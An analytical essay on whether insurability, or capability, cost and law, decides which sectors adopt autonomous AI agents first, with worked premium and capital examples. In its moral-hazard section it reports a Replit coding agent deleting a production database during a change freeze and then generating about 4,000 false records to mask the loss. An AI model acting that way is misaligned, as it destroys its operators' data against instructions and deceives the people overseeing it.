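# Does insurance decide which sectors adopt autonomous AI first?

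## What insurance does and when a risk can be insured

An autonomous AI, or AI agent, is a system that takes consequential actions, such as operating software or driving a vehicle, with little or no human approval of each step. Some analysts think the order in which industries adopt these systems depends less on what the systems can do than on whether anyone will insure the losses. Others think capability, cost and law determine the order and insurers follow.

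Both views rely on some basic insurance economics. An insurance policy is a contract in which a buyer pays a fixed price, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they occur. The buyers here are mostly deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than the developers that built it. A freight company that runs driverless trucks is a deployer, and so is a law firm whose AI agent files documents with a court.

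### Pooling, expected loss and the premium

Insurance works because losses that no single firm can predict become fairly predictable across many firms. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. Each firm's expected loss, the chance of the loss multiplied by its size, is $10,000. But most firms will lose nothing, and a few will lose $1 million, which might close them.

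If one insurer takes on all 1,000 risks, its expected losses are $10 million. If the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's loss doesn't change the chance of another's, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a year's total strays from the average) is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3 million. The insurer can plan on roughly ten claims, give or take three. Losses would be more predictable with 100,000 firms, because expected losses would be $1 billion and the standard deviation only about $31 million, or 3% of expected losses instead of 31%.

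An insurer takes on uncertainty and has to produce stability from it. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company, called this the insurance company's paradox in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984). His answer was the law of large numbers, the statistical rule that the example illustrates. In his account, an insurer gains stability from any new risk that reduces its expected fluctuations relative to its premium income, even if the risks are not identical or fully independent.

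The basic premium is the expected loss plus a loading, which is everything the insurer charges above the expected loss. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012), a study of insurance for people on low incomes, divides the loading into a charge for fluctuations in losses, a charge for the risk that the insurer has misestimated the average loss, and expenses. Insurers also need a return on their capital. In the example, a $13,000 premium would consist of $10,000 of expected loss and $3,000 of loading. Many firms would willingly pay the extra $3,000 to remove a 1% chance of ruin. The charge for misestimation is largest for new technology, because an insurer with no claims history has to charge for its uncertainty about the average loss, even if the product later proves safe.

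Few policies pay for everything. The policy limit is the most an insurer will pay, usually in total over a year. If a firm in the example bought a policy with a $250,000 limit and suffered the $1 million loss, it would bear $750,000. Many policies also set smaller sub-limits for particular types of loss. The buyer pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible.

Insurers buy reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to another insurer. This lets a small insurer write large policies and protects it against a run of bad losses. Berliner saw a practical limit to this spreading, reached when passing on more risk costs more than the added safety is worth.

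A firm can also self-insure, bearing its own losses either directly from its balance sheet or through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s for some of their cyber and platform liabilities, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper recommends that governments license private bodies to verify AI systems, and its sponsor, Fathom, promotes such bodies. It is still right that the parent company pays for every loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

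### When the losses arrive together

The saving in the example depends on the firms' losses being independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms run agents built on one AI model, and that there is a 1% chance this year of a fault in the model that costs every firm $1 million. Each firm still faces a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, and expected losses for the pool are still $10 million. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, as if it had sold a single policy for $1 billion. The standard deviation of its total payout is about $100 million.

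The two pools need very different amounts of capital, the money an insurer holds beyond what it expects to pay out. Regulators typically set the minimum so that the insurer could cover a loss expected only once in 200 years, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). (Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover.) With independent losses, a 1-in-200 year costs about $19 million, so the insurer needs about $9 million above the expected $10 million. With the shared fault, it costs the full $1 billion, so the insurer needs $990 million. If investors want 10% a year on that capital, it adds $900 to each firm's premium in the independent pool and $99,000 in the shared-fault pool. A firm in the shared-fault pool with an expected loss of $10,000 would then be charged about $109,000 before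 expenses, which hardly any firm would pay.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes, a case analyzed in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). As an insurer adds policyholders, the variance of the average loss (the standard deviation squared) approaches q(1 − q)(S − I)² rather than zero, where q is the chance of a shared fault, S is the average loss per firm in a year with the fault, and I is the average loss in a year without it.

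If the shared fault in the example occurs once in a thousand years and costs every firm $1 million, it accounts for only a tenth of the $10,000 expected loss per firm, and ordinary independent losses make up the rest. By that expression, the standard deviation of the average loss still never drops below about $31,000 per firm, however many firms join. For the pool of 1,000, the standard deviation of the total loss is about $31 million, ten times the figure when all losses are independent. A 1-in-200-year capital test would miss this fault because it is rarer than the events the test covers.

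It is uncertain how much of this danger AI agents pose today. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, the concentration assumed in the example. Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In 2024 a failure at one security supplier, CrowdStrike, stopped computers at many unrelated companies at once. Trout and colleagues nevertheless judge the present risk from AI low, or at least manageable if insurers write exclusions (wording that removes a type of loss from cover), because most deployments are still narrow. They expect that to change quickly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with what insurers publicly say they cover, and identifies dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest obstacle to insurance that is new with AI.

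### What the buyer knows and the insurer does not

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else pays for the loss. For example, a software company might let a coding agent work on its live database while an engineer approves every deletion. The engineer costs money and slows the work, so once the company has insured itself against the agent's mistakes, it has less reason to keep her there. The insurer may then end up covering an unsupervised agent at a price set for a supervised one. Trout and colleagues cite a real deletion, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit erased a production database during a freeze on all changes, then generated about 4,000 false records that masked the loss.

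Deductibles help because the buyer pays part of each loss. Insurers can also make cover conditional on audits, reporting or limits on use, but they then have to check that buyers comply.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to be the most eager to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues illustrate it with two companies whose voice agents give customers financial advice. One filters the agent's answers and has staff monitor it, and the other does neither. Suppose the expected loss is $5,000 for the careful company and $15,000 for the careless one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both the average, $10,000, plus loading. The careful company sees that it is overpaying and leaves, so the insurer has to raise the premium to at least $15,000 to cover the careless one. If this happens across a whole market, cover can shrink to the worst risks or vanish, even though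 a fair price exists for every firm.

There is some evidence of adverse selection in AI insurance, though it is weaker than it looks. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries and found the most demand for cover among firms that used generative AI often or had already suffered a severe failure. This fits adverse selection, but it also fits a market in which heavy users have more to insure. The damage from adverse selection comes from differences in risk that the insurer cannot see, and an insurer can ask about usage and past failures and charge for both.

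### Berliner's nine criteria

Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) gave the industry its standard checklist for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Biener and Eling sort the checklist's nine criteria into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What it means in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness | Losses happen by chance, mostly independently, and with a likelihood the insurer can estimate |
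| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The worst single event would not bankrupt the insurer |
| Actuarial | Average loss | A typical claim is moderate in size |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Losses are common enough for the insurer to learn from them |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection stay within bounds |
| Market | Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it |
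| Market | Cover limits | The limit is low enough for the insurer and high enough to be worth buying |
| Societal | Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not, for instance, reward crime |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

The checklist has no scoring rule, and experts disagree about parts of it. Berliner wanted losses to be frequent. Biener and Eling instead want a large number of policyholders, because handling many small claims can cost more than the cover is worth. Air Canada's chatbot supports their view, since the refund policy it invented led to a loss of 812 Canadian dollars, which an airline can bear without insurance.

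A market can still form for a risk that scores poorly on these criteria. The Geneva Association found generative AI weakest on the actuarial criteria, but cyber risk once did poorly on several of the same ones. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) studied 994 cyber losses and found that the losses were highly interrelated, the data scarce and the information gap between insurer and buyer severe. They concluded that these problems were holding back a sustainable market. Businesses now routinely buy cyber insurance.

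### The policies a business usually holds

An autonomous system can cause several sorts of loss, and a business normally spreads its cover over several policies:

- General liability pays when the firm's operations or products injure other people or damage their property.
- Professional liability, also called errors and omissions (E&O) or, in Britain, professional indemnity, pays when mistakes or negligence in the firm's services cost a client money.
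- Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, ransomware and network outages, including the cost of the response.
- Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) pays when someone sues a company's leaders over how they managed it.
- Motor insurance pays for the injury and damage that the firm's vehicles cause to others, and often for damage to the vehicles.
- Malpractice insurance is professional liability for clinicians, and pays when negligent treatment harms a patient.

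Apart from cyber and some motor cover, these policies pay for harm to other people. If a firm's AI agent wipes the firm's own records, there may be no injured outsider to bring a claim, and liability cover then pays nothing.

### Refused, expensive or too small

Arguments about AI insurance often fail to distinguish between insurers refusing cover, charging a high price for it, and offering it with a low limit. CSIS, for example, includes in the same warning insurers that will not cover AI "at any price" and insurers that will cover only a fraction of what a customer needs. The first results from an exclusion in the policy and the second from a small sub-limit, and they affect a firm's decision differently.

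Xu and colleagues offer a way to distinguish them. In their account, automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the risk that stays with the firm. Suppose an agent would save one of the 1,000 firms $50,000 a year with no extra spending on controls.

If insurers refuse cover, the firm pays no premium and carries the whole 1% chance of losing $1 million. A large bank could easily bear that risk, because the expected loss of $10,000 is small beside the saving. A company with $500,000 in reserves could be bankrupted. If cover is available but expensive, the firm's size matters less than how much the agent saves after the premium. At a premium of $30,000 the agent still pays for itself, but at $109,000 the firm must either go uninsured or leave the work with people. A low limit on cover is harder to spot from outside than a refusal or a high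 premium. With a $250,000 limit, the premium might be only about $3,000 and any survey would count the firm as insured, but it would still face a 1% chance of losing $750,000.

Even the bank may need a policy, however. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance, and some laws require it too, as nearly every US state does for cars. In these cases, an insurer's refusal can stop a firm that could easily have paid for the loss itself, while a policy with a low limit may be enough to let it proceed.

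## The case that insurance decides where autonomous AI is used first

Gregory Allen argues in a CSIS paper that for many American businesses, and perhaps most, "an activity that cannot be insured is an activity that is effectively prohibited." He calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States, although no legislature has voted on its rules. He warns that if most insurers refused to cover AI, the effect in the worst case would be close to that of strict government regulation.

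Trout and colleagues make the milder claim that businesses will hand work to agents at scale only once they have confidence in them, and that this confidence depends on insurers' willingness to absorb and manage the losses. An insurer provides both money and a judgment that customers can trust, because the insurer pays if the judgment is wrong. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain sell checks on AI systems, but most of them lose little when a system they approved fails. Brandon Nuttall, an executive at Xceedance, which sells services to insurers, similarly argued in 2025 that many companies confine agents to a single workflow because they fear failures and uncertain regulation, and that insurance would let them expand.

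These arguments are mostly about how fast businesses adopt AI. They imply an order of sectors only if a lack of cover hurts some sectors more than others, which it probably does. A software company needs nobody's permission to have an agent test its own code, and the likely worst outcome is some lost work. A trucking company has to satisfy a state government, a lender and its freight customers before it can put a truck on the road. If this view is right, agents should spread first through office work that stays inside the firm, and later to roads, building sites and hospital wards, even where the systems are just as capable.

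### Iranian oil in 2012

CSIS's main illustration comes from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off tankers carrying Iranian crude from protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for spills, collisions, injuries and damage to ports. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away ships that lack it, so owners stopped carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply without any navy having to stop a ship.

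The tanker case shows that a lack of insurance can stop a trade that is technically easy, but it is weaker as a parallel to AI. Governments withdrew the cover on purpose, and the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil in the same year, so the loss of insurance explains only part of the fall. The fall also depended heavily on the terminals' rule requiring insurance, because without it an owner willing to take the risk could have sailed uninsured.

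CSIS also cites a case in which insurers made the decision themselves. On March 5, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, they withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz. CSIS says the financial risk then became too high for shipowners, even if they could find willing crews. But the missiles and mines that led insurers to withdraw also threatened the ships, so it is hard to know how many owners would have sailed with cover.

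The argument about AI therefore depends on how many people in ordinary business refuse, like the oil terminals, to go ahead without proof of insurance.

### Who can demand cover

Customers are the most common example of parties that require insurance. They often ask a supplier for a certificate of insurance, which lists its policies and their limits, because they couldn't collect on a claim against a supplier with no insurance and no money. Commercial landlords ask their tenants for the same thing. Trout and colleagues list procurement teams rejecting uninsured AI as one way that missing cover could slow adoption. A start-up whose agent works well might still be unable to sign a contract with a hospital because it has no insurance.

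However, a certificate of insurance shows that a policy exists and usually gives little information about what the policy excludes. A landlord who requires a warehouse tenant to have $2 million of general liability cover may accept the certificate even if the policy excludes AI and the warehouse runs on autonomous forklifts. Customers and landlords can stop a deployment only if they ask specifically about AI.

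Lenders want cover because an accident can destroy the property that secures a loan or bankrupt the borrower. Trout and colleagues note that financiers won't lease aircraft to an airline without adequate insurance, and that bank loans can carry similar conditions. They also say that when insurers withdrew terrorism cover in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, major construction projects froze and commercial flights stopped until the government intervened. They fear something similar after an AI disaster. In their worst case, direct damage of about $100 billion could cost the US several trillion dollars of GDP over five years, as insurers, customers and investors pulled back together.

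Lenders have the most influence over autonomous systems with expensive hardware, such as trucks and warehouse robots. A law firm doesn't need to borrow money to subscribe to an AI agent, so its bank has a say only if an existing loan agreement sets insurance conditions for the whole business.

Where the law requires insurance, being unable to get it is close to a legal ban. Car insurance is the familiar example, and Massachusetts was the first state to require it, in 1927. A driverless taxi company that cannot meet the requirement cannot operate, however well its cars drive. Some states also require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, and many hospitals make it a condition of working there. But motor insurance laws often let the owner of a large fleet post a bond or prove that it can pay its own claims instead, and no such law covers most AI agents that work only in software. Yoshua Bengio,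 a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must.

Directors have a more personal reason to care, because without D&O cover they could lose their own savings if shareholders sue over a deployment that went badly. Some insurers have started filing AI exclusions for D&O policies too. A company can usually reimburse its directors, but not if it is bankrupt. A director of a small, thinly funded firm might therefore risk her house for a saving that goes mostly to the shareholders, so she could reasonably vote against an agent that would be profitable for the company. Boards rarely publish their reasons for turning a project down, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

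Using AI can also put a firm's existing cover at risk, and CSIS warns that some uses may void policies. Suppose a builder lets an AI agent schedule its cranes, and its liability policy has a broad AI exclusion. After an accident, the insurer might refuse a claim it would otherwise have paid. The builder would lose part of its ordinary accident cover, which could be worth far more than the agent saves.

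### Why the loss stays with the deployer

Standard contracts let a deployer recover very little of its losses from the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, according to CSIS. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's contract that lifts this limit for gross negligence, willful misconduct and indemnities (promises to cover another party's legal claims). Anthropic's commercial terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, set the same twelve-month limit and exclude lost profits, lost data and other consequential damages.

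Suppose a clinic pays $50,000 a year for a model, and an agent built on it causes $2 million of harm. Unless an exception applies, the clinic can recover at most $50,000, or 2.5% of the loss.

The indemnities are narrow. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover customers who build on its models against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as when the customer knew or should have known of the infringement. CSIS reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but not for death, injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud or harm done by an autonomous agent. A marketing firm therefore has some protection if an artist sues over an advertisement it generated, but the clinic has none if its agent approves the wrong dose.

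These limits bind only the companies that signed the contract. An injured patient can still sue the developer, as bereaved families have already sued OpenAI. But the clinic owes the patient a direct duty of care, so it is the more obvious defendant.

Developers use these limits to push losses onto their customers because they cannot fully insure themselves. CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while it faces claims in the billions. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. But both companies have kept growing with far less insurance than they might need, which is evidence against the strong form of CSIS's argument.

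Large deployers seem to behave similarly. CSIS says they routinely report accepting terms from model providers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because otherwise they would have to do without the best models. The claim that a lack of insurance amounts to a ban is more plausible for small firms, which have less money and less bargaining power.

### How the premium can change the order

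Cover that is available but expensive can also affect which projects a firm chooses. A simplified version of the condition that Xu and colleagues use for automation is:

net gain = saving − (1 + loading) × expected loss

The loading was 0.3 times the expected loss in the earlier pool of independent firms, and at least 9.9 times the expected loss when the firms all depended on one faulty model.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two agents (the figures here are invented). The first answers patients' billing questions, saves $400,000 a year and has an expected loss of $20,000. The second checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, saves $600,000 and has an expected loss of $100,000.

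| Loading | Net gain, customer-support agent | Net gain, medication-review agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $372,000 | $460,000 |
| 1.5 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| 3 | $320,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 | $280,000 | $0 |

The medication agent is worth more at a loading of 0.4, but the support agent is worth more at 3, even though neither agent's performance has changed. They are worth the same at 1.5, where the medication agent's extra $200,000 in savings equals 2.5 (1 + 1.5) times its extra $80,000 in expected loss. Above a loading of 5 the medication agent loses money, while the support agent remains worthwhile up to 19. This is the best argument that insurance affects the order of adoption as well as its speed. A rise in the loading costs most where the expected loss is large relative to the saving, and those tend to be the jobs in which mistakes injure people.

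The flip depends on several assumptions:

- The hospital can't do both projects at once. With enough money and staff it would start both at any loading below 5.
- The hospital buys full insurance. A large hospital group that bears its own losses has a loading close to zero, and would put the medication agent first, at $500,000 against $380,000.
- Both agents have the same loading. This probably favors the medication agent, since insurers tend to charge more where a single claim can be very large. If the support agent's loading stayed at 0.4, the medication agent would fall behind at a loading of about 1.3.
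- The expected loss is all new. Pharmacists make mistakes too, and if the hospital's premium for their errors falls, that reduction should count as part of the saving.

Capability still matters in this example. At a loading of 3, every dollar of expected loss costs the hospital four dollars, so a better medication agent with an expected loss below $70,000 would rank first again. High loadings make safer systems more valuable if the insurer can tell they are safer and lowers the premium.

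### How much adoption is at stake

There is little direct evidence of how much adoption depends on insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Insurance might reassure some of them, but others may have slowed down because the systems weren't good enough, which insurance wouldn't change.

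China's government treats insurance as a way to speed up adoption. In March 2026, four of its agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, which name AI as a priority and call for a national system of risk reserves. CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance in China grew about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. This growth in insurance sales doesn't show that Chinese firms used more AI as a result.

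*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates the same firms with and without access to AI insurance. Insurance raised final adoption from about 75% of firms to 84% and cut the average number of bankruptcies from 4.33 to 1.33. It worked mainly by paying part of a large loss when a firm was short of cash, which kept productive firms in business long enough to benefit from AI. The result depends on the simulation's decision rules and comes from only three runs with insurance and three without. Even so, it fits the milder claim better than the stronger one, since about three-quarters of the firms adopted AI with no insurance available.

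The most prominent estimate of the stakes is that about $200 billion of US GDP over a decade depends on what insurers do. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and appears in the report by Trout and colleagues. The calculation starts with a $30 trillion economy that grows 2% a year without AI, reaching $36.57 trillion after ten years. It then adds a 5.4% gain from AI, worth $1.97 trillion. The 5.4% comes from *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025).

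The IMF economists assume that AI raises a country's productivity in proportion to its score on an AI Preparedness Index, on which the US scores 0.77 out of 1. The company supposes that weak insurance would lower the US score to 0.71 and that strong insurance would raise it to 0.79, and it scales the $1.97 trillion in proportion. The lower score removes about $154 billion and the higher one adds about $51 billion. The headline figure of about $205 billion is the difference between the weak and strong insurance cases.

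The $205 billion figure compares a bad outcome with a good one, and only $154 billion of it is a loss from today's level of readiness. The full $205 billion is a gap in the size of the economy in the tenth year, about half a percent of GDP.

The two assumed scores have little support. Cerutti and colleagues describe the index as a simple average of four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labor market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. None of them measures insurance. The company attributes the whole change to regulation and ethics, which would have to fall by 0.24 to lower the index by 0.06. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) gives 2023 scores of 0.771 for the United States and 0.698 for France. On the company's assumption, weak insurance alone would therefore lower the US score most of the way to France's.

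The 5.4% gain also comes from the IMF paper's high-growth case. In its low-growth case the gain is 1.8%, which gives about $68 billion by the same calculation.

Even a reliable version of this estimate would not help settle which sectors adopt AI first, because the IMF model gives every sector in a country the same preparedness score. A lower score therefore shrinks the productivity gains of trucking companies and law firms by the same proportion.

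## The case that capability, cost and law decide, and insurance follows

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), two American law professors, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about AI liability insurance will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted." If they are right, insurers will cover the sectors that lack insurance today once there is enough business to insure. Capability, cost and law would then mostly determine which sectors adopt agents first.

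### Why insurers might catch up

Abraham and Sharkey start from the policies that businesses already own. Unless the insurer has added an exclusion, a general liability policy usually still pays for an injury if an AI system played a part. This is silent cover, meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Doctors who use AI tools still have their malpractice insurance, for example, as an interviewee told Insurance Business in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

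Abraham and Sharkey then predict that insurers will sell more affirmative insurance, which explicitly covers AI losses. They concede that only "tiny bits" of it exist so far. But cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

They want courts to expect this growth and to consider AI liability one category at a time. A court deciding who pays when a warehouse robot crushes a visitor's hand doesn't need to know whether insurers could survive a wave of copyright claims. Considering the categories separately also casts doubt on the idea that a shortage of insurance would lead to autonomous AI being adopted in offices before roads and building sites. Insurers have paid for road accidents and workplace injuries for about a century, so cover may be easiest to get for physical work. They have much less experience with an agent that gives thousands of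 customers the same bad financial advice.

Insurers have started adding AI exclusions, which CSIS treats as a retreat. A lawyer quoted in Covington's *Who Is Liable When Artificial Intelligence Makes Mistakes* (2026) thinks insurers are taking AI out of general liability policies so they can sell separate cover for it, as they did when data breaches became common. Competition may also limit the exclusions. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that softening prices for liability insurance make insurers reluctant to exclude AI. Some exclusions will be hard to enforce because an insurer may be unable to prove that AI had a part in, say, a cyberattack, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out.

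The weak point here is timing. CSIS estimates that cyber cover took about 20 years to mature, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the lack of loss data that held back cyber insurers may be as bad or worse for AI. Abraham and Sharkey could be right about where the market ends up while CSIS is right about the next decade. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal, because the question is which sectors adopt autonomous AI first.

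### Firms that can bear their own losses

A firm that can pay for its own losses doesn't have to wait for an insurer. In *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance* (1982), the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith pointed out that shareholders in a large public company can protect themselves by owning many stocks, so they gain little when the company insures against losses. The company may still buy insurance to make bankruptcy less likely, to satisfy a regulator, or because insurers are good at handling claims.

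A firm's need for insurance falls quickly as it grows, as a rough calculation shows. The earlier firm had a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If it judges a loss relative to what it has left (logarithmic utility) and has reserves of W million dollars, the most it should pay for full cover, in millions of dollars, is W × (1 − (1 − 1/W)^0.01).

| Firm's reserves | Most it should pay for full cover | Highest loading it should accept |
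|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million | $26,100 | 1.6 |
| $2 million | $13,800 | 0.38 |
| $10 million | $10,500 | 0.05 |
| $1 billion | $10,005 | 0.0005 |

At the $13,000 premium in the earlier example, the firm with $2 million should buy the policy, and the firm with $10 million should not unless a customer, a lender or the law requires it.

The formula doesn't work for firms with less than $1 million, because they can't lose more than they have. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A start-up with $50,000 has an expected loss of only $500 from the same agent, since its bankruptcy would leave the victims to bear the rest, so it has little reason to buy insurance or be careful. TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* suggests that smaller businesses may suffer most from reduced cover, which is plausible for a family firm with a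 building and some savings but less so for a start-up with almost nothing to lose.

The leading AI developers are the most visible firms that keep operating without full insurance. In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers wouldn't fully cover them, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). By then OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, at least 200 times its reported cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks.

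Anthropic had raised $32 billion when it agreed to its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so paying the full amount itself would have used less than 5% of that money. Insurance did not cover the full amount, Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026), though it is unclear how the cost was split. The company can now bear much larger losses. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

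Anthropic warns investors in the same filing that a severe AI incident could cause more harm than one insurer, or even the whole industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover. Sellers reports that Anthropic also discloses indemnities with no upper limit. Yet it keeps releasing models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it may delay or cancel a release if evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing. Lawyers list every danger they can think of in the risk sections of these filings, so the warning about insurers isn't evidence that Anthropic expects such a loss. But it does confirm that a company can carry on while knowing that its worst losses may be uninsurable.

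Large companies can also self-insure through captives, which are insurers they own. Naik reported in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (2026) that captives are growing along with AI data centers, although those captives insure physical risks rather than liability for an agent's mistakes. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants the leading developers to own an insurer together. He expects in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that, with their own money at stake, they would enforce standards on each other and review each other's incidents. Such a pool would do less to smooth losses. Pooling the independent risks of five equal members would reduce fluctuations relative to expected losses by only a little over half, and by even less if members made the same mistake.

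Developers are a poor guide to deployers in general. Investors gave the developers tens of billions of dollars in the hope of an enormous return, and they accept risks that the trustees of a regional hospital would not. The hospital may also have a lender that insists on insurance. Among deployers, large banks, retailers and technology companies and the biggest hospital groups could follow the developers' example.

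### Tasks, checking and reorganization

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains the pace of adoption with barely a mention of insurance. It argues that AI methods improve faster than people build useful products from them, and that organizations change how they operate more slowly still. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag furthest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms, so insuring it wouldn't have made it worth using.

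Companies take time to reorganize around a new technology, even when it works. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. A law firm that adds an AI agent to its existing routine of drafting, review and hourly billing might gain little for the same reason.

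Cost also affects which tasks firms automate. Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues estimated in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) that US firms would save money by automating only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do, measured by the wages spent on them. In their example, a small bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. General-purpose models have since made many such systems cheaper, because firms no longer need to train their own, so the 23% is probably out of date. Cost still favors automating tasks that many people do in the same way.

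Checking an agent's work can take almost as long as doing it. Suppose an agent drafts a report that would take an employee an hour. If a colleague needs 50 minutes to check it, the firm saves only ten minutes of work and still has to pay for the agent. Programmers can often check code with automatic tests that take seconds, so an agent that writes code might save them almost the whole hour. Coding would therefore be among the first jobs to go to agents even if insurance didn't exist.

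The law can also block a deployment directly. Most places let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs, so an insurer willing to cover an unsupervised prescribing agent couldn't make it legal there.

Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, who works with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people in high-stakes jobs such as medicine had taken up chatbots very quickly, often ahead of their institutions. This is a problem for the insurance argument too, since a doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone hasn't asked an insurer either. But she still makes the decision herself, and an institution has much more say over an agent that acts alone.

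Firms also rushed into generative AI even though it was well known to make up facts. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a McKinsey survey in which 92% of companies planned to spend more on it, and suggests that insurance exclusions might change their minds. The rush is weak evidence that insurance doesn't matter, because silent cover protected many of these firms at the time. Their behavior shows what businesses do when they are insured or haven't thought about insurance, but we can infer much less from it about what they would do after an insurer told them in writing that it would not pay.

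### How failure rates affect premiums

Insurers base premiums on how often a system fails and how much each failure costs, so a more reliable agent should be cheaper to insure. If well-insured sectors adopt agents first, the reason might therefore just be that agents work better in those sectors.

Small differences in reliability matter a lot for agents because they take many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so 98% of the time. The share of failed tasks would fall from 46% to 2%, which would cut the expected loss by a factor of 23 if every failure costs the same. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this arithmetic is probably too pessimistic.

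The pattern of a model's mistakes matters to an insurer as well as their number. Random mistakes are spread thinly across customers, so the losses are easy to pool. If the model always fails on one kind of request, every customer that sends such requests suffers the loss, and the insurer faces a small version of the shared fault described earlier. An insurer could therefore reasonably charge quite different premiums for two models with the same average score.

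Reliability lowers the premium only if the insurer has evidence of it, so for a while the premium will partly reflect how new the system is.

### How liability law changes what insurers can cover

Liability insurance pays what the law makes the policyholder owe, so a change in the law can make the same agent cheap or expensive to insure. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, has worked through a case where this matters.

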